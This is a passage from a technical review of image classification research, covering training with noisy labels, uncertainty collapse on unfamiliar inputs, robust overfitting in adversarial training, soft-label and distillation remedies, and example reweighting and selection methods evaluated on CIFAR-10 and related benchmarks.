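| DivideMix | 94.6 | 93.2 | 93.4 | 75.6 | – | – |
| Forward correction | 89.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 54.7 | – | 58.6 |
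| Forward correction with the margin term | 91.6 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 59.0 | 84.9 | 60.0 |

Six of the seven DivideMix accuracies in the benchmark by Mao and colleagues, including three of the four shown here, are identical to the best-epoch figures that Li and colleagues published in 2020, and may have been copied from them. Best-epoch figures also make a method look better than it is, because choosing the best epoch requires a test set with correct labels.

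The combined systems score well above forward correction, but the comparison is uneven because they also use data blending, guessed labels and sometimes a second network. Feng and colleagues point out that a trainer could in principle combine such techniques with either approach. On Clothing1M, a million shop photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text, their version of forward correction with pretraining and blended pictures reached 72.2% accuracy, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training and 74.8% for DivideMix.

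Human errors are harder to handle than random ones. According to Shi and colleagues, about 40% of the CIFAR-100N labels are wrong, yet ProMix reached only 71.7% accuracy when trained on them, compared with 79.3% under 50% symmetric (random) noise. The ranking of systems also changes between datasets. On Food-101N, a set of food photographs from the web, ProMix had the lowest accuracy of the seven systems in the benchmark, at 56.9%. RRL, which was in the lower half on most of the synthetic tests, came first with 85.0%. Mao and colleagues treat unusually low scores as possible implementation problems, so the 56.9% may reflect the settings more than the method.

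Training with noisy labels may not require a method designed for them. In *SURE*, Li, Chen and colleagues combined several general techniques for improving uncertainty estimates. They made no changes for label noise, yet reported the best results at the time on Food-101N and on Animal-10N, a set of animal photographs. It therefore makes sense to compare several methods on a small set of one's own data with carefully checked labels before choosing one.

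### Accurate classifiers that miss unfamiliar inputs

The methods above aim at accuracy on pictures from the known classes. A classifier in use will also receive pictures from none of them, and it should be uncertain about those. In the benchmark of May 2026, Mao and colleagues trained seven noisy-label systems, froze them and measured how well an uncertainty score separated CIFAR test pictures from unfamiliar ones. Their main score is the energy,

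$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k},$$

which is high when all the logits are low. The unfamiliar pictures came either from the other CIFAR dataset or from quite different sources, such as house numbers, textures and handwritten digits.

Systems with similar accuracy differed greatly in how well they recognised unfamiliar pictures. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, six of the seven had accuracies between 74.6% and 79.3%, but their AUROC for recognising pictures from CIFAR-10 ranged from 47.8%, slightly worse than chance, to 77.4%. In one extreme case, RRL classified 83.4% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly after training with 80% noise, but its AUROC for the quite different pictures was 30.8%, meaning that it was usually less uncertain about a texture or a house number than about a picture from a class it was trained on.

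Mao and colleagues trace the problem to the test pictures that the systems get wrong with low confidence. When a system is trained on noisy labels, these errors get about the same scores as unfamiliar pictures, an effect they call uncertainty collapse. DivideMix's AUROC for telling its own errors from unfamiliar pictures fell from about 71% with clean training labels to about 50% with noisy ones, although it made fewer errors. The systems ranked almost the same when the energy was replaced with the maximum probability, the margin or the entropy. Mao and colleagues suggest that conflicting labels make the network discard the details that distinguish one class from another, so difficult pictures end up between classes, where unfamiliar ones also fall.

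Most of the figures come from a single training run, so a difference of a few points between two systems means little. Some figures also look like duplicates. For five of the six systems tested on human labels, the AUROC is identical to one decimal place on two versions of CIFAR-10N. DivideMix has the same pair of scores, 49.2% and 93.1%, for two different kinds of noise. A fall from 71% to 50% is too large to dismiss on these grounds, but somebody should repeat the experiment with several runs.

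How much the collapse matters depends on what happens to the uncertain inputs. If the classifier refuses to label them, failing to distinguish pictures it would mislabel from unfamiliar ones does little harm, because it should refuse both. The distinction matters if, for example, a hospital sends difficult scans to a radiologist and scans of the wrong body part back to the technician. Results like RRL's are more serious, because the classifier would accept many unfamiliar pictures and confidently mislabel them. The problem does not always occur. On Food-101N, RRL had both the best accuracy and the best AUROC, at 97.7%.

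Mao and colleagues also tested a partial fix on PSSCL. During training, it creates artificial outliers near the boundaries between classes, using only examples whose labels the system treats as reliable, and pushes the outliers' energy away from that of those examples. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise, the AUROC for pictures quite different from the training data rose by 2.4 to 6.2 points, and accuracy rose slightly. With the least noisy version of the human labels, that AUROC rose from 82.6% to 96.2%. The gains were less consistent for unfamiliar pictures that resemble the training data.

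## Giving adversarial examples better labels

Adversarial training may create wrong labels even when a dataset's original labels are all correct, because it alters the pictures and keeps their old labels. This could explain why adversarially trained networks get worse if training goes on for too long. Softer labels largely prevent this decline, whether or not the explanation is right.

### Robust overfitting

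In ordinary training, test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so people train for as long as is practical. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that longer adversarial training can make a network less robust on test images. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks of up to 8/255 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, 56.8% of test images withstood a ten-step PGD attack. By the end of training, only 48.6% did, even though the robust loss on the training images had kept falling. This decline, called robust overfitting, also occurred on ImageNet, where robust accuracy against attacks of up to 4/255 fell from 37.3% to 14.5%.

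The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch that does best on held-out images. Rice and colleagues chose an epoch using 1,000 held-out images, and its test result was within 0.2 points of the best epoch's. Neither weight penalties nor data augmentation alone did better than early stopping. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched TRADES, a newer method that had seemed clearly superior.

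Early stopping can lower accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy), which often peaks later. In Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, a ResNet-18 had 47.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.7% clean accuracy at its best epoch for robustness, compared with 41.4% and 84.9% at the last epoch.

### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

Suppose a picture certainly shows a ship. An attack adds traces of other classes, so an ideal classifier would now give "ship" a probability of only 0.9. Adversarial training still uses the original label, which gives "ship" a probability of 1. Dong, Liu and Shang count this mismatch as label noise and measure it by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. In this example, the distance is 0.1. The share of wrong labels in an attacked training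 set is at least the average of this distance, apart from a small sampling error.

They then prove that an attack of size $\varepsilon$ causes such a mismatch. With probability $1-\delta$, the noise rate $p_e$ satisfies

$$p_e \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_m(1-q)}{L} - \frac{\varepsilon\sigma_M}{2}\right) - s.$$

Here $q$ is the data quality, meaning the average true probability of the label over the $N$ unaltered training images. $L$ limits how fast the label's probability can change as the image changes, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_M$ are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability within the attack limit. The last term, $s$, is the sampling error, which equals $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2N)}$, or about 0.006 for 50,000 images and $\delta = 0.05$.

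The proof follows one gradient step of the attack, which lowers the label's probability by about $\varepsilon$ times the size of the gradient. The term with $\sigma_M$ accounts for curvature. The gradient is at least $\sigma_m$ times the distance to the nearest picture that certainly belongs to the class, and that distance is at least the gap between the label's probability and 1, divided by $L$. An ambiguous picture therefore has a nonzero gradient, and the attack lowers its label's probability further. The gradient is zero at a picture that certainly belongs to its class, so the bound does not guarantee any drop there. Label noise should therefore grow with the size of the attack and shrink as data quality improves, although the bound stops rising once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $(1-q)\sigma_m/(L\sigma_M)$.

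The bound relies on the demanding assumptions that the original labels contain no errors, the attacker uses the ideal classifier, and the curvature is non-zero in every direction. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and some combinations of them probably hardly matter. In that case $\sigma_m$ is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. It seems more useful for showing what the noise depends on than for estimating its rate.

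A second theorem replaces the ideal classifier with a trained one, but it requires the trained classifier's predictions to be close to the true probabilities. The guarantee that they are close relies on training images lying near one another. If every image needs its own neighbourhood, the error term for ten classes exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance. Larger neighbourhoods reduce this term but increase another.

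Dong, Liu and Shang illustrate the effect with many copies of one picture whose class is certain. If an attack shifts a probability of 0.1 to the other classes, keeping the original labels introduces at least 10% label noise. Adversarial training alters every picture, so even a slight shift adds up over the dataset.

However, this 10% mismatch may do less harm than 10% ordinary label noise. With 10% symmetric noise, some ships are labelled "truck", and the network has to memorize a wrong answer. Here every copy is labelled "ship", which is still the most likely class, so a network that fits the labels predicts the right class but too confidently. The label is wrong in the ordinary sense only if the attack makes another class more likely. This seems to happen, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label.

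### Tests of the label-noise theory

If altered images with their original labels cause the overfitting, it should also occur without the min-max procedure. Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on these fixed images with standard training. The new network clearly overfitted when the attacks were large, such as 16/255. It did not overfit on unaltered images or on images with random Gaussian noise, even at 80/255, a size they chose to make the test error comparable. Altering the images is therefore not enough to cause overfitting. The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the labels, because an attack also adds patterns specific to the network that produced it, and a new network might learn those.

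In adversarial training itself, overfitting depended on the attack limit and the data quality as the bound suggests. The high-quality data consisted of the images whose labels had the highest probability under an ensemble. These images are also easy to learn, which makes the test hard to interpret.

The longest experiment tested for epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. In ordinary training, this usually requires a lot of label noise. Rice and colleagues had considered robust overfitting separate from double descent, because longer training reduced robust accuracy at every network size while larger networks did better. Dong, Liu and Shang trained for far longer with a fixed learning rate, and the robust test error of a fairly large network fell again after about 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network's error fell and then rose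 without falling again, and a small network's error fell throughout, as happens in ordinary training with noisy labels. The second fall also appeared with two schedules that change the learning rate smoothly, but not within 1,000 epochs with the usual stepwise cuts. These results fit the theory, but they could have other causes.

### Mixing the label with a robust network's prediction

The usual label is one-hot, meaning that it gives one class a probability of 1. Dong, Liu and Shang replace it with an estimate of the attacked picture's true class probabilities. They first train a network adversarially in the usual way. A second network with the same architecture then trains on the target

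$$\tilde y = \lambda\, f(x';\mathcal{T}) + (1-\lambda)\, y,$$

where $f(x';\mathcal{T})$ is the first network's prediction for the attacked picture $x'$, softened by temperature scaling, and $y$ is the one-hot label. Training a "student" network on the predictions of a "teacher" is called distillation, or self-distillation if both have the same architecture. The temperature corrects the teacher's confidence on pictures that it gets right, and mixing in the label helps on pictures that it gets wrong.

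Suppose that the teacher's logits for an attacked image of a ship are 2 for ship, 1 for plane and 0 for truck, with the other classes far below. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 1.47, the value found for CIFAR-10, they become 0.57, 0.29 and 0.15. Mixing these with the one-hot label at $\lambda = 0.8$ gives a target of 0.65 for ship, 0.23 for plane and 0.12 for truck. If the student gives "ship" a probability of 0.9, a one-hot label would push the ship logit up with a strength of 0.1, while the soft target pushes it down with a strength of 0.25, so training doesn't drive the student toward certainty.

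The mixture can also give another class more probability than the labelled one. This happens when the teacher's probability for the other class exceeds its probability for the labelled class by more than $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, which is 0.25 for $\lambda = 0.8$. For example, if the label is ship and the teacher gives plane 0.6 and ship 0.3, the target gives plane 0.48 and ship 0.44. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a common setting, no other class can exceed the labelled one.

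They choose $\mathcal{T}$ and $\lambda$ by minimising the cross-entropy on attacked validation images, much as in calibration. The mixture cannot include a validation image's own label, because $\lambda = 0$ would then look perfect. They instead use the predictions of a network that has overfitted to one-hot labels by the end of ordinary adversarial training. In a grid search on CIFAR-10, the fitted values also gave the best robust accuracy. They admit that one pair of values improves the targets only on average, and that the teacher's predictions may be poor estimates for individual images. The teacher also requires its own training run.

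### Soft labels from the network's own history

Two other methods need only one training run. Temporal ensembling, which Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) adapted in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each unaltered training picture:

$$\mathbf{p}_i \leftarrow 0.9\,\mathbf{p}_i + 0.1\, f(x_i).$$

The loss keeps the one-hot label and adds the squared distance between the prediction for the attacked picture and the normalized average. The weight of this added term grows during training, so the network can fit easy pictures early, and the term keeps it from becoming certain about hard ones after the learning rate drops.

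*Soften to Defend*, by Li, Yu and colleagues, proposes self-guided label refinement, which changes the training target. The method blends the model's predictions for the unaltered and attacked images and averages the blend over the course of training. It then mixes this average with the one-hot label, giving the average weight $r$ and the label weight $1-r$.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first three rows come from Dong, Liu and Shang, the next three from Dong, Xu and colleagues, and the last two from Li, Yu and colleagues. Label smoothing spreads a fixed share of the label's probability equally over all classes.

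| Training target | AutoAttack accuracy, best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy, last epoch | Clean accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot label | 47.4 | 41.4 | 84.9 |
| Self-distillation, temperature 2, λ = 0.5 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 85.5 |
| Self-distillation, fitted values | 49.1 | 48.8 | 84.5 |
| One-hot label | 47.7 | 41.8 | 84.8 |
| Label smoothing | 49.0 | 44.4 | 85.2 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.6 | 49.6 | 82.8 |
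| One-hot label | 47.7 | 40.2 | 82.4 |
| Self-guided refinement | 51.2 | 50.2 | 83.0 |

At the last epoch, the three main methods gain 7 to 10 points over one-hot labels. The best epoch is the fairer comparison because early stopping requires almost no extra computation. At that epoch, fitted self-distillation gains 1.7 points, temporal ensembling 2.9 and self-guided refinement 3.5. These differences are too small to rank the methods. Li, Yu and colleagues probably copied their figures for temporal ensembling from the earlier work, since the two sets match after rounding, even in a column where the earlier work used ten PGD steps and theirs lists twenty.

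Label smoothing, which softens all labels equally, still loses 4.6 points after its best epoch. Some images therefore seem to need softer labels than others, but researchers disagree about what distinguishes those images.

### Memorizing one-hot labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the memorization of one-hot labels. They first tested how much an adversarially trained network can memorize by giving CIFAR-10 images completely random labels. Ordinary training fits such labels easily, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had shown. PGD adversarial training failed to converge on them, regardless of the architecture, optimizer or number of attack steps, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the same training images, with and without attacks.

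The difference comes from the loss. TRADES uses the cross-entropy on the unaltered picture plus a weighted penalty for differences between the predictions for the unaltered and attacked versions. With random labels, the network began to memorize the unaltered pictures in the first 25 epochs and fitted the attacked ones later. PGD training fits the attacked pictures from the start. These change whenever the weights change, which makes the gradients unstable. When Dong, Xu and colleagues began with the loss on unaltered pictures and gradually shifted to the loss on attacked ones, PGD training converged as well. The network therefore has enough capacity to memorize attacked pictures with arbitrary labels. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout made little difference to whether TRADES could memorize them.

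They argue that on real labels, the network first learns the easy pictures and later memorizes hard ones near the decision boundary, which should get low confidence under attack. As evidence, they report that robust overfitting disappears when the attack limit is small. They also find that two networks trained from different starting points largely agree on which pictures have a high loss under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so the difficulty seems to come from the pictures themselves.

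This account is largely compatible with that of Dong, Liu and Shang, since one describes where the mismatch comes from and the other how the network responds to it. Neither piece of evidence shows that the hard pictures have wrong labels, because the network may be unable to learn them even with good labels.

### Pictures that a network cannot learn robustly

Lee and Chung (2026) argue for this last possibility in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. For each of four architectures, they trained 60 networks using six forms of adversarial training and evaluated each at its best epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For a much larger network, WRN-34-10, the number was 1,559. If an attack had removed the class from these images, a larger network could not have recovered it. Memorization may still explain part of the difference,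 because the networks were tested on training images and a larger network can memorize more of them by its best epoch.

They support the explanation with a theorem about a two-layer network and two classes. Most pictures contain a robust pattern that the network can learn, but a few contain one that it cannot represent. Once the network has learned the first pattern, its gradients shrink on most pictures but not on these few. With one-hot labels, the remaining gradients make the network fit random details of individual pictures, which an attacker can exploit on new pictures. The robust error is then close to one half or higher, whereas it goes to zero without the unlearnable pictures. A teacher that gives the unlearnable pictures equal probabilities for both classes prevents this memorization over a long training period. A confident teacher has almost the same effect as one-hot labels.

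Replacing up to 20% of the learnable images in CIFAR-10 with unlearnable ones increasingly reduced robust accuracy with one-hot labels or a confident teacher, but robust accuracy stayed stable with an uncertain teacher. A second experiment compared two teachers across five distillation methods. On the unlearnable images, the confident teacher's predictions had an average entropy of 0.059 and the uncertain teacher's had 1.882, out of a possible 2.303 for ten classes. The confident teacher's students averaged 40.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the uncertain teacher's students averaged 50.6%. Among publicly available robust networks, more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students.

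This result is hard to reconcile with the label-noise theory, which suggests that a better teacher should estimate the true probabilities better. The theory could still hold if strong teachers are overconfident about images similar to those they trained on, but low entropy alone is not enough to tell whether they are. Either way, the result is useful for choosing a teacher. One can train a single reference network, collect the training images that it gets wrong under attack at its best epoch, and prefer the teacher whose predictions on those images have the highest entropy. A teacher with the student's architecture should come from its best epoch, because in Lee and Chung's experiments a teacher from the last epoch made the student's overfitting worse.

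### Labels from a clean-trained network

A teacher that is not robust can still make its student more robust. In *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, Zhou and Pei (2025) asked why some researchers had found teachers trained only on clean examples helpful and others had found them harmful. They ran five existing methods with a clean-trained teacher. With ResNet-18 as the student, all five had lower robust accuracy than plain PGD training, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. With the larger WRN-34-10, all five had higher robust accuracy than plain PGD training, by 1.4 to 3.8 points.

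Zhou and Pei suggest that a clean-trained network learns several features of each class, such as a ship's hull and its funnel, while an adversarially trained one may learn only one. The teacher's predictions therefore contain useful information, but they are too hard for a small student to copy. Zhou and Pei made the task easier by starting the student from the clean-trained weights and softening the teacher's predictions. ResNet-18 reached 51.9% under AutoAttack and 83.5% on unaltered images. Their PGD baseline scored 43.8% under AutoAttack, about four points below the best epochs in the table above, so the true gain is probably nearer four points than eight.

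This method uses the teacher's prediction for the unaltered picture as the target for the attacked one. It helps even though it ignores any shift in the true class probabilities, so correcting that shift can't be the only way soft labels work. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that there is still no unified explanation of why soft labels both raise peak robustness and reduce overfitting.

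### Recognising labels that are too soft

If the labels are too hard, robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising while robust accuracy on held-out images falls. Labels that are too soft make the network underfit, and clean and robust accuracy fall together. Li, Yu and colleagues varied the weight $r$ of the network's own predictions at a temperature of 1:

| $r$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
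|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 82.4 | 83.5 | 82.8 | 78.5 | 69.1 |
| Robust accuracy | 43.7 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 52.7 | 48.3 |

At $r = 0.6$, clean accuracy is 5 points below its peak, while robust accuracy has lost only 2.2, so clean accuracy gives the earlier warning here. Robust training accuracy that levels off below 100% is not a problem in itself, because this should happen when a network ignores unlearnable pictures.

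The best setting does not carry over from one method to another. Dong, Liu and Shang's fitted $\lambda$ of 0.8 works with a teacher that has finished training, whereas $r = 0.8$ makes a network learn mostly from its own predictions before it has finished training. The best temperature also varies. In Zhou and Pei's experiments with a clean-trained teacher, robust accuracy rose from 53.4% at temperature 1 to 56.8% at 5, then fell to 56.4% at 6.

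A more direct check is to compare the student's accuracy with its average confidence on attacked held-out images that have reliable labels. If it gets 50% of them right with an average confidence of 35%, its training labels were probably too soft. A best-fitting temperature below 1 for the student's logits also shows that its predictions are not confident enough. One can then lower the teacher's temperature or give the one-hot label more weight. It also helps to list the training images whose soft target favours a class other than the label. If people still see the labelled class in these images, the student is being trained on the teacher's mistakes, and $\lambda$ is too high.

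## Choosing which examples adversarial training emphasises and which data to add

Soft labels change what a network learns from each attacked image. A trainer can also change how much each image counts, attack only some of the images, or add new ones, and an uncertainty score can guide each choice. Added data has so far improved robustness much more than weighting.

### Weighting images by their PGD step count

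Adversarial training requires a lot of network capacity, because the network must correctly classify the whole neighbourhood of each image. In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that networks that easily fit the unaltered CIFAR-10 images still made errors on the attacked training images after 100 epochs. They argue that if capacity is limited, training should give more weight to the images closest to the decision boundary. As training goes on, the network classifies more attacked images correctly, and they attribute robust overfitting to these easy images outweighing the few that the network still gets wrong.

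They estimate the distance to the boundary with the PGD step count, $\kappa$. The attack starts from the unaltered image, and the count goes up by one before each of its $K$ steps if the network still classifies the current version correctly. An image that the network misclassifies without any attack has a count of 0, and one that it first misclassifies after the fifth step has a count of 5. With $K = 10$, an image first misclassified after the tenth step has a count of 10, and so does one still classified correctly after all ten steps. The count needs almost no extra computation, since adversarial training runs these steps anyway.

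The step count is a rough measure of distance to the decision boundary. With a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps, and later steps mostly rearrange the perturbation without making it larger. The difference between a count of 6 and a count of 9 therefore depends more on how long the attack took to find a way across the boundary than on how far away the boundary is.

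The weight of an image is

$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\big)}{2},$$

where $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and $\lambda$ shifts the curve. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda = 0$ in their main experiment and −1 in several others. For $K = 10$ the weights are:

| Step count | Weight with λ = 0 | Weight with λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99995 | 0.9997 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
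| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.000006 |

The trainer then rescales the weights in each batch so that they average 1. In a batch of just these three images, the weights become 2, 1 and 0 with $\lambda = 0$, and 2.7, 0.3 and 0 with $\lambda = -1$. Before rescaling, the weight drops sharply as the count rises. With $\lambda = 0$, it falls from 0.98 at a count of 3 to 0.02 at a count of 7.

Early in training, the network's boundaries are poor and the counts are not very informative, so all images keep equal weights for the first 60 of 120 epochs. On a wide network, WRN-32-10, weighting raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 52.0% to 57.8% at the best epoch and from 46.7% to 53.8% at the last epoch. Clean accuracy fell by about one point.

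The method gives the largest weights to images that the network misclassifies before any attack, some of which may have wrong labels. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues mention that one could discard images far on the wrong side of the boundary as outliers, but they did not do so.

### Why the gains vanished under other attacks

The first evidence of a problem with weighting came from the same work. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks with the C&W attack, which tries to make the highest-scoring wrong class outscore the correct one instead of raising the cross-entropy loss. Accuracy fell to around 40%, with or without weighting.

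*Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) then found a simple attack that did more damage. The researchers multiplied the logits by ten before the softmax while PGD searched for a perturbation, and tested the resulting images on the original network. PGD+ is a stronger version of PGD, with five random starts of 40 steps each.

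| Training | PGD-20 | PGD-20, logits × 10 | PGD+ | PGD+, logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.7 | 52.6 | 46.1 | 50.0 |
| Geometry-aware weighting | 53.8 | 43.9 | 50.3 | 43.3 |

Scaling the logits made the attack weaker against plain adversarial training and much stronger against the weighted network. Under the strongest attack in each row, weighting made the network about three points less robust. More PGD steps would not have exposed this weakness. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had tried up to 100 steps and saw accuracy level off, and Hitaj and colleagues note that even 200 very fine steps hardly lowered accuracy.

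Hitaj and colleagues attribute the false robustness to masked gradients, which scaling the logits is supposed to restore. This explanation is doubtful, because Croce and Hein showed that multiplying the logits normally shrinks the cross-entropy gradient. A more likely explanation is that the weighted network's probabilities are too flat. Once PGD fails to break an image, that image's weight drops to almost nothing, and training stops widening the gap between the right class and the others.

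Suppose that an image of a ship has a logit of 1.0 for ship, 0.8 for plane and 0.5 for each of the other eight classes. A cross-entropy attack pushes the wrong logits up in proportion to their probabilities, so only 14% of the push goes to plane, the class closest to overtaking ship. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises plane's share to 72%, so the attack concentrates on that class, much as the C&W attack does.

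The weighting rule also has a weakness, because the step count comes from the same kind of attack that the network trains against. An image that PGD cannot break within ten steps gets almost no weight, even if a different attack would break it easily. Training then mainly improves robustness to PGD, so the PGD score rises without much gain in overall robustness.

*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that accuracy also tends to fall as the logits are scaled up for MAIL, another method that emphasises images near the boundary. For the paper's new loss, accuracy under logit scaling stayed above accuracy under AutoAttack, so passing the scaling test is not enough to establish robustness either.

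Zhang, Zhu and colleagues reported one AutoAttack score, for a network trained with 500,000 extra images. It reached 59.64%, compared with 59.53% for the same recipe without weighting, a difference of 11 test images out of 10,000. They used a perturbation limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. This version also barely tests the original idea. It trains on both a PGD and a C&W attack of each image, and the weight only divides the penalty between the two, so an image far from the boundary keeps its full influence.

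### Extra weight on misclassified images

Adversarial examples are defined only for images that the network classifies correctly, so it is unclear how adversarial training should treat images that the network already misclassifies. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, tested how much these images matter. They trained a small network adversarially on CIFAR-10 until it classified 87% of the unaltered training images correctly. They then took the 13% that it got wrong and an equal number that it got right, and retrained the network several times, treating one group differently each time.

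Leaving misclassified images unattacked reduced robustness drastically, whereas leaving correctly classified images unattacked reduced it only slightly. The strength of the attack on the misclassified images hardly mattered, and a single-step attack did about as well as a ten-step one. Changing the loss on these images mattered a great deal, and robustness improved most when that loss included the TRADES penalty.

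Their method, MART, turns this into a loss for every image:

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1 - \max_{k \neq y} p_k(x')\Big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\big(1 - p_y(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the unaltered image, $x'$ is the attacked one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second term grows with the probability that the network gives the most likely wrong class for the attacked image. If the right class has a probability of 0.5 on that image, the first two terms add up to 1.20 when the most likely wrong class has 0.4, but 0.80 when it has 0.1. The third term is the KL divergence multiplied by $1 - p_y(x)$, which is 0.1 for an image whose labelled class gets a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 for one whose labelled class gets 0.2. The same divergence therefore adds eight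 times as much to the loss for the second image.

In MART's own tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 55.6%, against 47.6% for plain adversarial training and 50.3% for TRADES. MART was also the most accurate under the C&W attack. Wang, Zou and colleagues also looked for signs of masked gradients. Stronger attacks lowered accuracy more than weaker ones, attacks with access to the weights worked better than attacks without, and a gradient-free attack did no better than PGD.

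AutoAttack still reversed the ranking of MART and the unweighted recipe of Carmon and colleagues. With 500,000 extra images and the same WRN-28-10 architecture, MART had the higher robust accuracy under PGD, 65.0% to 63.1%. On the RobustBench leaderboard, the MART network has 56.3% under AutoAttack and the Carmon network 59.5%. The MART network there has slightly higher clean accuracy than the one in the paper, so it may come from a different run, but a five-point swing is too large to explain that way. MART's checks were reasonable by the standards of 2020, but it would be unwise today to trust any weighting method on PGD scores alone.

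### Attacking only some of the images

Uncertainty can also decide which images are worth attacking. A ten-step attack makes up most of the computation in adversarial training, and Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, reduce it by attacking only a quarter of each batch. They draw these images at random, with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{1}{|m| + \text{a small constant}},$$

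where $m$ is the logit margin of the labelled class. An image with a margin of 0.5 is about ten times as likely to be attacked as one with a margin of 5. The absolute value means that a margin of −5 counts the same as 5, so, unlike geometry-aware weighting, this rule rarely picks images that the network confidently misclassifies. The loss on attacked images covers only the chosen quarter, and a second loss covers the whole batch without attacks. For the first two epochs the choice is uniformly random, because early margins are unreliable.

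On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the results were:

| Images attacked | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.7 | 38.0 |
| Random quarter | 71.3 | 30.2 |
| Quarter with small margins | 79.3 | 40.3 |
| Quarter with gradients typical of the batch | 73.5 | 32.2 |

Choosing by margin clearly beat choosing at random. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256, only 22% less, although the method skips three quarters of the attacks. Ye and colleagues give no AutoAttack scores, and their baseline is weak compared with the ResNet-18 that Dong, Liu and Shang trained on one-hot labels, which reached 47.4% under the stronger AutoAttack. The selective method might not beat a well-trained baseline.

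Entropy can replace the margin as the criterion for choosing which examples to attack. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, train a network to detect weak hearts in children from electrocardiograms. In each iteration, they attack only the 30% of recordings whose predictions have the highest entropy. Random-looking changes to a heart recording would often be physiologically impossible, so they attack a compressed representation of the recording and then decode it. Their aim is to help hospitals with little data rather than to protect against attackers, and they report competitive detection with a tenth of their training set, particularly for some groups such as patients with pacemakers. The method still has to score every recording, which offsets part of the computation saved by attacking fewer of them.

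There is also evidence against the idea that images near the boundary matter most. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines boundary images as those that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, can make it misclassify. Reducing the attack on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero while training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 hardly changed robustness, but it did change clean accuracy. Reducing the attack on the other images seriously damaged robustness.

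This finding conflicts with geometry-aware weighting and MAIL, and supports methods that put less weight on boundary images. It need not conflict with Ye and colleagues, because a quarter of each batch, drawn by margin, probably covers a much wider range of margins than the images that an attack at a tenth of the limit can break. Training is unlikely to make those easily broken images withstand an attack ten times as large, so extra weight on them may be wasted. It can more realistically help images that only just fail at the full limit. A weight that peaks at a step count of 0 therefore emphasises the images that training is least likely to make robust.

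### Pseudo-labelled images

Adversarial training seems to need more data than ordinary training, and in 2019 two groups showed that the additional images do not need human labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*) and Uesato and colleagues (*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*) used almost the same procedure. They first trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images and used its predictions as labels (pseudo-labels) for the new ones. They then trained a second network adversarially on both sets, with a factor that sets how much the pseudo-labelled images count. The first classifier does not need to be robust, because it only sees unaltered images.

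According to Wang, Zou and colleagues, Carmon and colleagues used the TRADES loss, while Uesato and colleagues added the TRADES penalty to the cross-entropy on the attacked image. Carmon and colleagues selected 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. Most images in that collection show none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so they chose the ones that the classifier assigned to each class with the highest confidence.

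RobustBench lists an accuracy under AutoAttack of 59.5% for Carmon and colleagues' network and 56.0% for Uesato and colleagues' network. TRADES reached 53.1% without extra data, on a somewhat larger network. Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labelled images therefore added about six points, far more than any weighting method has gained under AutoAttack.

### Generated images and the confidence filter

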